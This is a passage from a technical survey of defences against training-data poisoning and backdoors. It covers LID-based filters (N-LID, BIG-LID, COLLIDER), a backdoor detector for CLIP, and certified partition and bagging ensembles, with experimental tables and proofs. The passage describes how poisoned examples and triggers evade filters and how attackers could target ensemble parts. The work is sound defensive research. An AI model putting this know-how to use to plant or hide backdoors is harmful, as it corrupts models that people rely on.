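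The rescaling makes every weight depend on the most extreme score. Suppose the scores run from 0.5 to 3 and the poison is at 3, so its weight is 0. Adding one more example with a score of 250 raises the convex weight at 3 to 0.86. Near-duplicates can produce such a score, because their LID is close to zero and N-LID divides by it. Capping the scores before rescaling would prevent this.

The next table shows how each defence changed the average squared error compared with undefended ridge regression. The attack is the stronger of the two versions from the earlier re-test of TRIM.

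| Data set | N-LID, distributions known | N-LID, convex curve | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | −87.27% | −66.83% | −38.13% | +53.26% | +99.81% |
| Loans | −7.53% | −12.16% | −1.59% | +33.36% | +22.22% |
| Radio transmitters | −20.53% | +0.30% | +31.76% | +20.36% | +28.61% |
| Electrical grid | −4.29% | −2.84% | −6.74% | −5.92% | −7.18% |
| Computer performance | −80.64% | −76.12% | −86.24% | −70.24% | −35.55% |

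A defender could use only the convex version without knowing the poison. It clearly helped on three data sets but made no difference on the radio data, where the version with known distributions cut the error by a fifth. Against the milder attack, TRIM beat the convex version on house prices (−70.43% against −67.74%), and RANSAC beat it on computer performance (−83.37% against −76.63%).

N-LID lost to other methods on the grid and computer datasets, which have only 12 and 6 features. Weerasinghe and colleagues explain that LID can't vary much with so few features, so the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlap. RANSAC and Huber regression do well only on these two datasets. Ordinary robust regression may therefore be the better choice for a table with few columns.

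It is unclear how much the poisoning increased the error without a defence. The paper's text gives the increase on house prices as 25.6%. Removing all of that increase would lower the error by only 20%, so that figure can't have been calculated the same way as the 87% reduction in the table. The increase may have been 25.6-fold.

On the radio data, the attack changed the predicted risk by at least 10% for 45.51% of the transmitters. With the known-distribution version of N-LID, no transmitter's predicted risk rose by more than 10%. N-LID is fairly quick on small data sets because it computes the scores only once. On the house-price data, training with the convex curve took about 11 times as long as plain ridge regression, while TRIM took about 20 times as long.

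### BIG-LID

Nonlinear models can fit a few points closely, so poisoned examples can distort predictions near those points without shifting the whole fit. *Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) adapts the 2018 gradient attack to such models. The attack makes each poisoned example by copying a clean one and moving the copy only a limited distance.

Their defence combines LID with a measure of influence:

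1. Train the model on all the data.
2. For each training example, compute how much the error on a validation set would change if the example moved slightly. Keep a fixed number of the most influential examples.
3. Fit two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) to the logarithms of these examples' LIDs, and treat the curve with the higher LIDs as the poison.
4. Add every example that probably belongs to that curve to a list of suspects.
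5. Give all the suspects the same low weight and retrain.
6. Repeat with the examples that aren't yet on the list. At the end, return the model that had the lowest validation error.

Step 2 is necessary because poison is rare. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the clean scores would outnumber the poisoned ones nine to one, and the second curve might fit some feature of the clean data instead. The two groups are closer in size among the most influential examples.

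Step 3 is less well founded. Weerasinghe and colleagues justify the bell curves with a theorem that LID estimates are approximately normal when the neighbourhood is large. But the theorem describes the error in one point's estimate, and doesn't imply that the true LIDs of different clean points follow a bell curve. The procedure also fits two curves when there is no poison, and then treats the clean examples with the higher scores as suspect.

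Choosing the model by validation error limits the harm from such mistakes. However, the algorithm as printed excludes the first model, which is trained before any weights are lowered. Anyone implementing BIG-LID should add that model to the candidates, so that clean data can keep its original weights.

The experiments used three data sets with poisoning rates up to 10%. At 10%, the attack raised the squared error of an undefended model by 7.4% on appliance data, 24.4% on house prices and 28.8% on heart disease data. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on the appliance and house data up to a poisoning rate of 6%. BIG-LID did better than TRIM, RANSAC, Huber regression, SEVER and a label-correcting method called DUTI in most of the tests. In another test, the attacker tried to keep the poison's LID low.

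TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than no defence in most cases. This is a serious result for TRIM, which its developers designed to resist poisoning but tested only on linear models. The attack leaves poisoned examples close to clean data, so their residuals look ordinary, while some genuine examples in a nonlinear data set are hard to fit. TRIM drops those genuine examples, and Weerasinghe and colleagues believe that losing them did more harm than the removed poison would have done.

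#### Does the validation set have to be clean?

BIG-LID uses the validation set to find influential examples and to choose the final model. The paper presents the method as making no assumptions about the attack or the data, but does not specify whether the validation set is clean.

The validation set probably has to be clean, so a defender should treat a small trusted one as a requirement. Suppose a good model has a mean squared error of 0.0100 on clean examples and 0.25 on poisoned ones, while a compromised model has errors of 0.0124 and 0.20. On a clean validation set, the good model has the lower error. If 10% of the validation set is poisoned in the same way, the good model's error is 0.0340 and the compromised model's is 0.0312, so the procedure returns the compromised model.

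### Reducing weight or deleting

When Weerasinghe and colleagues deleted the examples that BIG-LID flagged, the overall error went up. By the eightieth round, the flagged examples included more than half of the poison on all three data sets, but they also included clean data. Even a small share of the clean data can outnumber the poison. For example, if a data set has 900 clean and 100 poisoned examples, flagging 60% of the poison and 10% of the clean data flags 60 poisoned examples and 90 clean ones.

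A low weight does less damage to the 90 because an example's influence depends on what else is nearby. Suppose a flexible model predicts the weighted average response in each region of the data. One region has nine clean responses of 0 and a poisoned response of 1. The prediction there is 0.1 if the poisoned example has full weight, but only 0.011 if its weight is cut to 0.1. Another region has a single clean example, which the filter wrongly suspects. Even at a weight of 0.1, that example still determines the prediction in its region, whereas deleting it would leave the model with no data there.

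Reducing the weight of a poisoned example that is alone in its region achieves little, though a penalty on large model parameters helps somewhat. The choice of weighting curve therefore depends on how repetitive the data is and how sure the defender is that the suspected examples are poisoned. In the linear experiments with N-LID, the harshest curve worked best because other examples could replace the clean ones it suppressed, but in nonlinear regression there were often no such replacements.

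### COLLIDER

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *COLLIDER*, apply LID to deep networks with backdoors, and they delete the suspects. Before each pass through the data (an epoch), COLLIDER selects a subset S of each class to train on. It looks for the subset that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\ \min_{j\in S}\big(d_{ij}+\lambda\,\mathrm{LID}(x_j)\big)$$

where d_ij is the distance between the loss gradients of examples i and j, and λ sets the importance of LID. Every example in the class is matched to a representative in S with a similar gradient, and the second term favours representatives with a low LID. The exact problem is NP-hard, so COLLIDER uses a fast approximate search.

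COLLIDER selects images by gradient on the reasoning that clean images have similar gradients, while poisoned images have larger, more scattered ones. This difference fades after the first few epochs, so COLLIDER adds LID at epoch 30 or 50, once the network has learned useful features. Until then, it selects by gradient alone. It estimates LID from the network's own outputs, using only neighbours with the same label, and averages the estimates over several epochs. In every epoch, it also permanently deletes the few images in each class with the highest averages.

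The deletion may be more important than the formula, which can favour a poisoned image. Suppose nine clean gradients are almost identical, one poisoned gradient is at a distance of 10 from them, and S has room for two images. Leaving out the poisoned image adds 10 to the sum, so the sum is smallest when S includes it. With λ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, a LID of 20 adds a penalty of only 0.2 for including it.

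The main experiments poisoned 10% of the images in one class, which in CIFAR-10 is about 1% of the training set. COLLIDER kept 30% of each class in CIFAR-10 and 40% in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each entry below gives the accuracy on clean images followed by the attack success rate.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, fixed patch (BadNets) | CIFAR-10, correct labels | SVHN, striped trigger |
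|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.19% / 99.98% | 92.46% / 100% | 95.79% / 77.35% |
| Spectral signatures | 92.05% / 1.18% | 92.24% / 0.53% | 95.38% / 77.30% |
| SPECTRE | 91.28% / 98.17% | 91.78% / 0.51% | 95.41% / 8.51% |
| Neural attention distillation | 72.19% / 3.55% | 70.18% / 3.44% | 92.41% / 6.99% |
| Gradients only | 84.86% / 74.93% | 83.87% / 7.78% | 92.30% / 24.30% |
| COLLIDER | 80.66% / 4.80% | 82.11% / 5.19% | 89.74% / 6.20% |

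Spectral signatures and SPECTRE remove training examples whose features in a trained network are outliers, then train again. Neural attention distillation is designed to erase the backdoor from a network that has already been trained. Only COLLIDER and neural attention distillation kept the success rate of all three attacks below 10%. The LID step made the largest difference against the fixed patch, although the result without it varied widely between runs.

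COLLIDER lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. Spectral signatures stopped both CIFAR-10 attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, so COLLIDER is worth the lost accuracy mainly to a defender who does not know which kind of trigger to expect. It also trains only once, which made its runs 22% shorter on average than those of spectral signatures.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tried to recover accuracy by using the deleted images without their labels. This raised accuracy by 4 points against the fixed patch and slightly lowered the attack success rate, but against the striped trigger it raised the attack success rate from 6.20% to 31.17%. COLLIDER was also less effective on a 12-class subset of ImageNet with 40% of one class poisoned, where it reduced the attack success rate from 49.36% to 19.11% and accuracy from 91.43% to 85.15%.

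The number of neighbours k had a large effect on the attack's success. In the supplement to *COLLIDER*, when the defence kept half of each class, the fixed-patch attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 67.01% of the time with k = 20, 15.20% with k = 60 and 8.94% with k = 95, while accuracy dropped by less than 2 points. The supplement also mentions using a clean validation set to choose the model, although the main paper lists not needing clean validation data as an advantage. It is unclear how the experimenters kept this set clean, because they drew it at random from the training data after adding the poison.

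### Does poison have a high or a low LID?

N-LID reduces the weight of examples whose LID is low compared with their neighbours', whereas BIG-LID and COLLIDER treat examples with high LID as suspicious. Yet the three papers give nearly the same reason, that an attack moves examples away from the clean data and leaves them with unusual distances to their neighbours.

That reasoning favours a high LID. Weerasinghe and colleagues published bounds in 2021 that link larger moves to higher LIDs, and they present these bounds as the justification that earlier LID defences lacked. But an isolated point with a high LID has a low N-LID. The three points from the previous section can serve as an example, assuming that every ordinary point has a LID of 3.63.

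| Position of the point | LID | N-LID | Weight on the convex curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among ordinary data | 3.63 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Isolated | 19.6 | 0.19 | 1 |
| In a tight group far from the rest | 0.29 | 5.6 | 0 |

N-LID removes the tight group but gives the isolated point more than twice the influence of an ordinary point. A rule that treats high LID as a sign of poisoning would instead keep the tight group and reduce the isolated point's influence.

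The poison may have clustered more tightly in one set of experiments than in the other. In the N-LID experiments, the attacker could move examples anywhere within the range of the data, and the most effective poison for linear models lies near the corners of that range. With up to 20% of the data poisoned, many poisoned examples could have gathered there. In the BIG-LID experiments, each example had to stay near its starting point, so the poison was probably more scattered. This would explain both results, but neither paper measures the clustering.

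A point's LID can also be high overall but lower than its neighbours'. Suppose ordinary points have a LID of 5 and a poisoned point has a LID of 10. If the poisoned point's neighbours average 29, its N-LID is 29/10, or 2.9. Weerasinghe and colleagues plot the LIDs of clean and poisoned examples in the N-LID paper, but discuss only how much the two groups overlap.

Another possibility is that the printed N-LID formula has its numerator and denominator swapped. N-LID is modelled on the local outlier factor, which divides the density of a point's neighbours by the point's own density. An outlier has a low density, so its ratio is high. If LID replaces density, the ratio for an isolated outlier is low, because its own LID is high. The code for N-LID is public, and a defender who plans to use it should check which way round the ratio is.

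In the COLLIDER paper, Dolatabadi and colleagues measured higher LIDs for poisoned images than for clean ones. This is surprising because backdoored images share a trigger, so a network that has learned the trigger should place them close together, and tight groups tend to have a low LID. Perhaps the network hadn't learned the trigger, since COLLIDER was filtering out most of the poison. A stamped picture of a cat with the label "aeroplane" would then still be placed among the cats, far from most other images with its label. This would also fit the smaller gap they found for the attack with correct labels, whose stamped images belong to the target class. They attribute this to that attack's fainter trigger, and no experiment separates the two explanations.

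Together, the papers support only the claim that poison often has unusual LID scores, which is weaker than what any of them claims alone. Whether the scores are unusually high or low depends on the attack, the neighbours and perhaps the distance measure. A defender can check this by adding simulated poison to a trusted sample, as K-LID's first step requires. The simulation should include both scattered poison and groups of near-copies, because a rule that assumes the wrong direction can give the poison more influence than it had before.

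### Later work and independent evidence

There is little independent evidence for these defences. Sarah Erfani co-wrote all four papers, and the results above come from the methods' own developers. Dolatabadi and colleagues mention a related detector by Jin and others, which uses LID to find backdoored images but takes its features from a network trained on clean data, which a defender may not have. This detector lends some support to the idea, but it isn't a replication of any of the four papers.

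Recent work that detects poison with LID is also scarce. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) study CLIP, which trains a model to match images with their captions. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a model by poisoning only 0.01% of its training pairs. Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones in the model's internal representation.

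They considered LID as a score but chose two measures of relative distance, the simplified local outlier factor and the dimensionality-aware method of Anderberg and colleagues. Even the plain distance to the kth nearest neighbour could beat detectors designed for backdoors, including anti-backdoor learning. The defence can clean CC3M, a web data set with millions of images, in under 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. It also found an accidental backdoor in the original CC3M data that a popular open-source model had already learned.

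This is the most practical result for neighbourhood filters so far, and it doesn't require LID as the main score. Someone choosing a filter should compare any LID-based method with a simple distance ratio on the same features before accepting the added complexity.

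## Training on subsets and taking a vote

The filters described so far can fail when poisoned examples have ordinary losses and neighbourhoods. A vote among models trained on different subsets of the data avoids this problem, because a poisoned example can affect only the models trained on it, however ordinary it looks.

Leo Breiman proposed bagging, the best-known method of this kind, in 1996 as a way to make predictions more accurate. Each model trains on its own "bag" of examples, which the defender draws at random from the data with replacement, so the same example can appear in a bag more than once.

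Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) applied bagging to poisoned data in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier. Earlier studies had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most outlying examples are less likely to be drawn. They tested the idea on a widely used spam filter and a web-based intrusion detection system. They called the results preliminary but very promising, and offered no proof.

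Standard bagging can't support a proof of this kind. Each bag is made by drawing N examples with replacement from a data set of N, so the chance that it misses a particular example is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. A single poisoned example therefore gets into about 63% of the bags and can affect most of the models. The argument from outliers also assumes that poison is an outlier, which it doesn't have to be. In 2020, two groups independently proved guarantees that don't need this assumption, by making the subsets so small that most of them contain no poison.

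### Splitting the data with a hash

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into T parts that don't overlap:

1. Compute a number from each example by a fixed rule, called a hash function. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide that number by T and use the remainder as the number of the example's part.
3. Train one model on each part.
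4. For each new input, let the T models vote. If two classes tie, choose the one with the lower class number.

With T = 50, for example, an image whose pixel values add up to 104,233 goes into part 33, because dividing 104,233 by 50 leaves a remainder of 33.

The rule must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples to the parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one example at the top of the list would push every later example into the next part and so change all 50 models. With a hash, the new example joins one part and every other example stays where it was.

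Training must also be repeatable. The proof requires that a model vote the same way as before if its part of the data hasn't changed, but ordinary neural network training depends on random numbers and the order of the examples. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and use the part's number as the random seed.

They also had to correct code from an earlier project. It scaled the images with constants computed from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have slightly affected every model. They instead computed the constants separately for each part. A defender who builds such an ensemble should look for the same fault in anything the models share, such as a feature extractor trained on all the data.

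The hash doesn't have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can change a pixel or two to send a poisoned image to any part they choose, but the proof still holds.

### The certificate is half the vote gap

Suppose v_A models vote for the winning class A and v_B for some other class B. Inserting or deleting one training example changes one part, and therefore at most one model. The worst that this model can do is switch from A to B, which narrows the gap by two votes. After r insertions or deletions, the gap is at least

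$$v_A-v_B-2r$$

If a tie goes to A, then A still wins as long as this is at least 0. If a tie goes to B, it must be at least 1. The largest number of changes that A is certain to survive is therefore

$$R=\left\lfloor\frac{v_A-v_B-\tau}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where τ is 0 if A wins ties and 1 if B does, and the brackets mean rounding down. The defender computes R against every other class and keeps the smallest value, which usually comes from the runner-up. This R is the certificate for the prediction.

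Suppose that 30 of 50 models vote for A, 12 for B and 8 for other classes.

| Insertions or deletions | Worst possible vote, A to B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 to 20 | A wins |
| 9 | 21 to 21 | The tie-breaking rule decides |
| 10 | 20 to 22 | B wins |

The prediction stays the same after any 9 insertions or deletions if ties favour A, (30 − 12)/2, and after any 8 if ties favour B, (30 − 12 − 1)/2 = 8.5 rounded down. With 50 models, the certificate can't exceed 25 even if the vote is unanimous.

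A defender has only the received data, which may be poisoned. The certificate still works because the proof holds for any two data sets that differ by at most R examples, whichever of them is clean. If the models trained on the received data vote 30 to 12 for A and ties favour A, removing up to 9 examples would not change the prediction. So if the attacker inserted at most 9 examples, the clean data would have led to the same prediction.

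Unlike TRIM, this method also doesn't require the defender to guess the number of poisoned examples before training. Each prediction comes with the number of poisoned examples it can withstand, so the defender can judge whether an attacker could have poisoned more.

### Why an altered example counts as two changes

Levine and Feizi treat an alteration as a deletion followed by an insertion. Changing an image usually changes the sum of its pixels, which may move it from part 33 to part 7, for example. The model for part 33 then loses a genuine example, the model for part 7 gains a harmful one, and both may change their votes. A certificate of 9 insertions or deletions therefore covers 4 altered images.

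Flipped labels are an exception here because the hash depends on the sum of the pixels and not on the label. An image with a flipped label therefore stays in its part and can affect only one model. A certificate of 9 then covers 9 flipped labels, although they count as 18 changes under the general theorem. A defender who included the label in the hash would lose this advantage.

### When only the labels can be wrong

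Sometimes the attacker can change labels but not images, for instance when the defender collects the photographs and pays strangers to label them. Levine and Feizi have a stronger version for this case. Each model can learn from all the images, since they are trustworthy, but uses only the labels from its own part of the data.

To avoid repeating the compute-heavy step T times, the defender first trains one network on all the images, without labels, to learn a useful representation of them. Each of the T models is a small classifier on top of that network. The defender can also sort the images and assign them to the parts in turn, because an attacker who can't add or remove images can't change the order. This makes the parts equal in size, which a hash does only approximately.

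The most extreme example uses the 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST. Levine and Feizi give each part a single label, so there are 13,007 models. An algorithm first sorts the images into two clusters without looking at the labels. Each model then uses its one label to decide which cluster is the 1s and which is the 7s. The ensemble classifies 95.5% of test images correctly, and all of those predictions are certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total. The ensemble tolerates so many flips because the clustering separates the digits almost completely without labels, and the labels only have to determine, by majority vote, which cluster is which. The certificate would not apply to an attacker who could insert images, because those images could interfere with the clustering.

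### Results for deep partition aggregation

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three image collections. The median certificate is the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%, meaning that at least half of the test images are classified correctly and certified against that many changes. The traffic signs are the German photographs in 43 classes used in the earlier tests of BaDLoss.

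| Data set | Changes covered | Number of parts T | Average examples (or labels) per part | Accuracy without an attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Insertions and deletions | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Traffic signs | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
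| MNIST | Flipped labels | 3,000 | 20 | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flipped labels | 1,000 | 50 | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | Flipped labels | 400 | 98 | 95.80% | 176 |

When MNIST is split into 3,000 parts, each model learns from about 20 images and is right only 49.54% of the time, yet the vote is right 93.36% of the time. The models' wrong answers are spread over the other nine digits, so the right digit usually gets the most votes.

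For flipped labels, the baseline is an earlier certified defence by Rosenfeld and others, which trains linear classifiers on randomly flipped labels. Its median certificate was 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST, where its accuracy without an attack was below 60%.

The certificates for insertions are much more useful on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The median certificate on MNIST covers 509 inserted images, which would make up 0.84% of the training set, a realistic amount for an attacker to control. The median on CIFAR-10 covers only 9, which would make up 0.018%. The backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 in the earlier sections used from 25 images to about 5,000. They might still fail against the ensemble, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The certificates are smaller on CIFAR-10 because photographs are harder to learn from than digits, so the defender can't divide them among thousands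 of models, and using fewer models lowers the number of insertions the proof can cover.

### Random bags and the 2δ rule

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, keep Breiman's random draws but make the bags small. Let each bag have m draws from N examples, and suppose the attacker has altered r of the N. One draw misses all the altered examples with probability 1 − r/N, so the probability that the bag contains at least one of them is

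$$\delta=1-\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right)^{m}$$

For N = 10,000 and m = 200, δ is 2.0% when r = 1 and 18.1% when r = 10.

The certificate applies to the vote over all possible bags. Let p_A be the probability that a model trained on a random bag votes for the winning class A, and p_B the probability that it votes for the runner-up B. To see how far an attack can change these probabilities, suppose the training set has 10,000 numbered examples and the attacker has altered r of them. We draw 200 numbers at random and use them to fill two bags, one from the clean data and one from the altered data.

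With probability 1 − δ, none of the numbers belongs to an altered place. The two bags are then identical, and so are the votes of the models trained on them. The votes can differ only in the remaining share δ of cases. The attack can therefore lower the probability of A by at most δ and raise the probability of B by at most δ, and A is certain to win if

$$p_A-\delta>p_B+\delta,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p_A-p_B>2\delta$$

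Suppose the vote has the same proportions as before, with 60% for A and 24% for B, a gap of 36 percentage points. The prediction is certified against nine altered examples, which make 2δ equal to 33.0%, but not against ten, which make it 36.3%. With these settings, no prediction can be certified against more than 34 altered examples, because at 35 the required gap is more than 100%.

### Why the bound can't be improved

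This argument assumes the worst case, in which every affected model switches from A to B. Jia and colleagues show that it can't be improved without knowing more about how the models learn. They use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Here the two distributions are those of bags drawn from the clean data and from the poisoned data.

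Suppose again that the attacker has only altered examples. The possible bags then fall into three groups:

| Contents of the bag | Probability with clean data | Probability with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| At least one original that the attacker has altered | δ | 0 |
| At least one altered version | 0 | δ |
| Untouched examples only | 1 − δ | 1 − δ |

The defender knows the vote shares p_A and p_B but not which bags produce which votes. The lemma identifies the worst arrangement for A, in which as many of A's votes as possible come from bags that are likely with clean data and unlikely with poisoned data. All the bags in the top row therefore produce votes for A. When the attacker alters the data, those bags disappear and A's share falls to p_A − δ. The bags in the middle row replace them. These bags have probability zero with clean data, so the observed votes don't limit how they vote.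 In the worst case they all vote for B, whose share rises to p_B + δ.

These are the same two quantities as in the simple argument, so the 2δ rule is exactly the worst case. Jia and colleagues complete the proof by constructing a learning algorithm that behaves this way. It produces the observed vote shares on clean data, yet a suitable choice of one more altered example makes A lose or tie. (The proof sets aside tiny rounding terms and assumes that the two vote shares are possible ones for the number of classes.)

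The proof uses an artificial algorithm that depends on whether particular examples are present and learns nothing sensible from the rest. A real network trained on 199 good images and one bad one will often vote as it would have without the bad one. A prediction may therefore withstand many more poisoned examples than its certificate guarantees, but proving this would require assumptions about the learner.

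### Insertions and deletions under bagging

Jia and colleagues count an altered example as one change and give separate formulas for attackers who can only insert or only delete examples. The table compares the two methods for a vote of 60% to 24%, with 10,000 training examples and subsets of 200, so deep partition aggregation has 50 parts. The figures assume that ties favour the winner.

| What the attacker can do | Deep partition aggregation | Bagging, exact vote shares known | Bagging, shares estimated from 1,000 models |
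|---|---|---|---|
| Alter examples | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Insert examples | 9 | 15 | 11 |
| Delete examples | 9 | 22 | 14 |

Bagging withstands more insertions because the attacker can't aim them. An inserted example gets into bags at random, including those whose models would have voted for B or some other class, where changing the vote gains the attacker less. An attacker who knows the hash can send every insertion to a part whose model votes for A. A deletion does less damage under bagging because no poisoned bags replace the ones that contained the deleted example. The remaining bags become more likely, so A loses votes without B gaining the same number.

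An attacker who can add, delete and alter training examples is no more dangerous than one who can only alter them. Jia and colleagues found that the certified accuracy curves for the two attackers coincide, and their formula implies the same for any prediction that has a certificate.

Overlap between bags matters less. Two poisoned examples may fall into the same random bag, which wastes one of them, but if the data is split into separate parts, an attacker can always spread them over different parts. Levine and Feizi compared the two methods for 60,000 examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels. A random subset without repeated examples has a 15.4% chance of including a flipped label, while up to 16.7% of separate parts include one. The required gap is 30.8% for random subsets and 33.3% for separate parts.

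### Estimating the vote

The values in the right-hand column of the table are lower than those in the middle one because the defender can't know p_A and p_B exactly. With 10,000 examples and 200 draws there are 10^800 possible bags, too many to train a model on each. The defender instead trains T models on T random bags and estimates p_A and p_B from their votes.

Jia and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson bounds, a standard method for proportions. The winner's lower bound is the smallest p_A at which the probability of getting at least as many votes as it did is no less than a chosen failure probability divided by the number of classes. The upper bound for each other class is the largest share at which the probability of getting so few votes meets the same threshold. If the lower bound for A exceeds the upper bound for every other class, the defender applies the 2δ rule to the difference. Otherwise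 the algorithm abstains.

Suppose there are ten classes, the failure probability is 0.001, and 1,000 models cast 600 votes for class A and 240 for class B. The lower bound for A is 0.54 and the upper bound for B is 0.29. The gap the defender can rely on is 0.25 instead of 0.36, so the certificate falls from 9 altered examples to 6. If only 50 models vote, 30 to 12, the bounds are about 0.33 for A and 0.51 for B, and the algorithm abstains. Deep partition aggregation gives a certificate of 8 or 9 insertions for the same 30-to-12 vote, because it makes no random draws and so has no sampling error.

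One set of models can serve for all the test inputs, but the failure probability must then be shared among them. For 10,000 test inputs, each gets a ten-thousandth of 0.001. In the example, the reliable gap shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.19. The defender can then be 99.9% confident that none of the 10,000 certificates is too high. (Anyone who implements this should take the upper bound from a statistics library. The formula printed in the paper gives the bound for one vote fewer than the class received.)

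Sampling leaves another small gap in the guarantee, because the proof covers the vote over all possible bags, not just the sampled ones. If the vote was close, a defender who retrained 1,000 models on different bags might get another answer by chance, even without an attack. In exchange, the proof holds for any learning algorithm, including one whose results vary from run to run, so the defender doesn't have to fix seeds and sort files.

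### Results for bagging

On MNIST, with 1,000 models each trained on 100 draws, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned examples among the 60,000. With 100 poisoned examples, 2δ is about 31%. So for 91.1% of the test digits, the right class led by more than 31 percentage points after allowing for sampling error.

They also compared bagging with older certified defences on the 1s and 7s. With 1,000 models and 50 draws for each, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% against 50 poisoned examples, while the older defences had a certified accuracy of zero. One of those defences adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, and another randomly flips features and labels. Both train every model on the whole data set, including the poisoned examples, and rely on the noise to mask their effect. Subsets protect better because most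 of the models are trained without any poisoned examples.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 models with 500 draws each, and the certified accuracies are shown only as curves. With these settings, the certificate for a test image can't exceed 65 altered training images out of 50,000, even if all 1,000 models agree. Certified accuracy rose considerably when the models started from the features of a network already trained on ImageNet and used only 100 draws each. This assumes that nobody has poisoned the ImageNet network, since every model in the vote depends on it.

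Levine and Feizi state that their median certificates are larger than those of Jia and colleagues on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The comparison is fair for inserted images, but for altered images Levine and Feizi's figures must be halved, so the 448 changes on MNIST amount to 224 altered images.

Later methods weight the votes differently or let the subsets overlap in a controlled way, and they certify somewhat more robustness. There may be little room for further improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), deep partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture about the limits of robustness is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible. The choice of learner would then matter more than the voting scheme.

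### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers every attack that stays within the count, even if the attacker knows the data, the hash, the learning algorithm and the test input, has unlimited computing power and can place the poison anywhere. The guarantee for TRIM also holds against any choice of poison, but it limits only an average error, not the error of any one prediction. Some papers use "certified defence" for a guarantee about average accuracy, which, unlike a certificate for a vote, usually assumes that the test data and the clean training data come from the same distribution.

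The certificate gives no guarantee against more insertions than the certified number. A prediction certified against 9 insertions may change with 10, and an attacker who can submit thousands of examples has little reason to insert only 9.

Each certificate also concerns a single prediction. In a medical system, one patient's dose category might have a vote of 48 to 1 and the next patient's a vote of 21 to 20. Reporting the gap with each prediction would let a doctor treat the second one with suspicion. Certified accuracy summarises these certificates over a test set, and the result is pessimistic, because it lets the attacker choose a different set of poisoned examples for each input. Suppose three models vote on three inputs:

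| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Y | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Z | Right | Wrong | Right |

The vote is right for all three inputs, but a single inserted example could overturn the result for any one of them, so certified accuracy against one insertion is zero. However, no single insertion can overturn all three results. Poisoning model 1 can change the results for X and Z but not Y, and poisoning either of the other models also leaves one result unchanged. Lowering overall accuracy is therefore harder than certified accuracy implies. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) addresses how to certify many predictions together.

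Against a backdoor, the defender needs a certificate for the input that contains the trigger. A certificate for an ordinary photograph of a stop sign doesn't extend to the same sign with a patch on it, because the patched photograph is a different input with its own vote. The defender can compute a certificate for that input when it arrives. If the models vote 40 to 5 for "stop sign", 17 inserted training examples can't have changed the result. But the published certified accuracies come from test images without triggers, and the votes on triggered images might be closer, since a patch can confuse even a model trained on clean data.

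A certified prediction can still be wrong. The certificate guarantees only that a limited number of changes to the training data wouldn't alter the prediction. If the clean data contains hardly any patients with a rare gene variant, nearly all the models may vote for the same wrong dose for such a patient, and the wide margin gives that dose a large certificate. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the experimenters know the right answers for the test set. In use, the defender sees only the votes and can't tell from the margin whether the prediction is right.

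## Choosing the number and size of subsets

Someone who sets up deep partition aggregation has one main number to choose, the number of models T. The certificate for a prediction is half the vote gap, or roughly

$$R\approx\frac{T\,g}{2}$$

where g is the winner's lead as a share of all the votes. Raising T leaves each model with fewer examples, N/T on average, so the models make more mistakes and g shrinks. The certificate improves only while T grows faster than g shrinks.

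### What more models gain and cost

Levine and Feizi tried several values of T on each data set. The table also lists the lead that each median certificate implies (2R/T) and the total training time on one graphics processor.

| Data set | T | Examples per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate | Implied lead | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 75% | 6.6 h |
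| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 34% | 13.5 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 36% | 1.2 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 4% | 2.4 h |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | – | 5.0 h |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 80% | 2.2 h |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 8% | 2.7 h |

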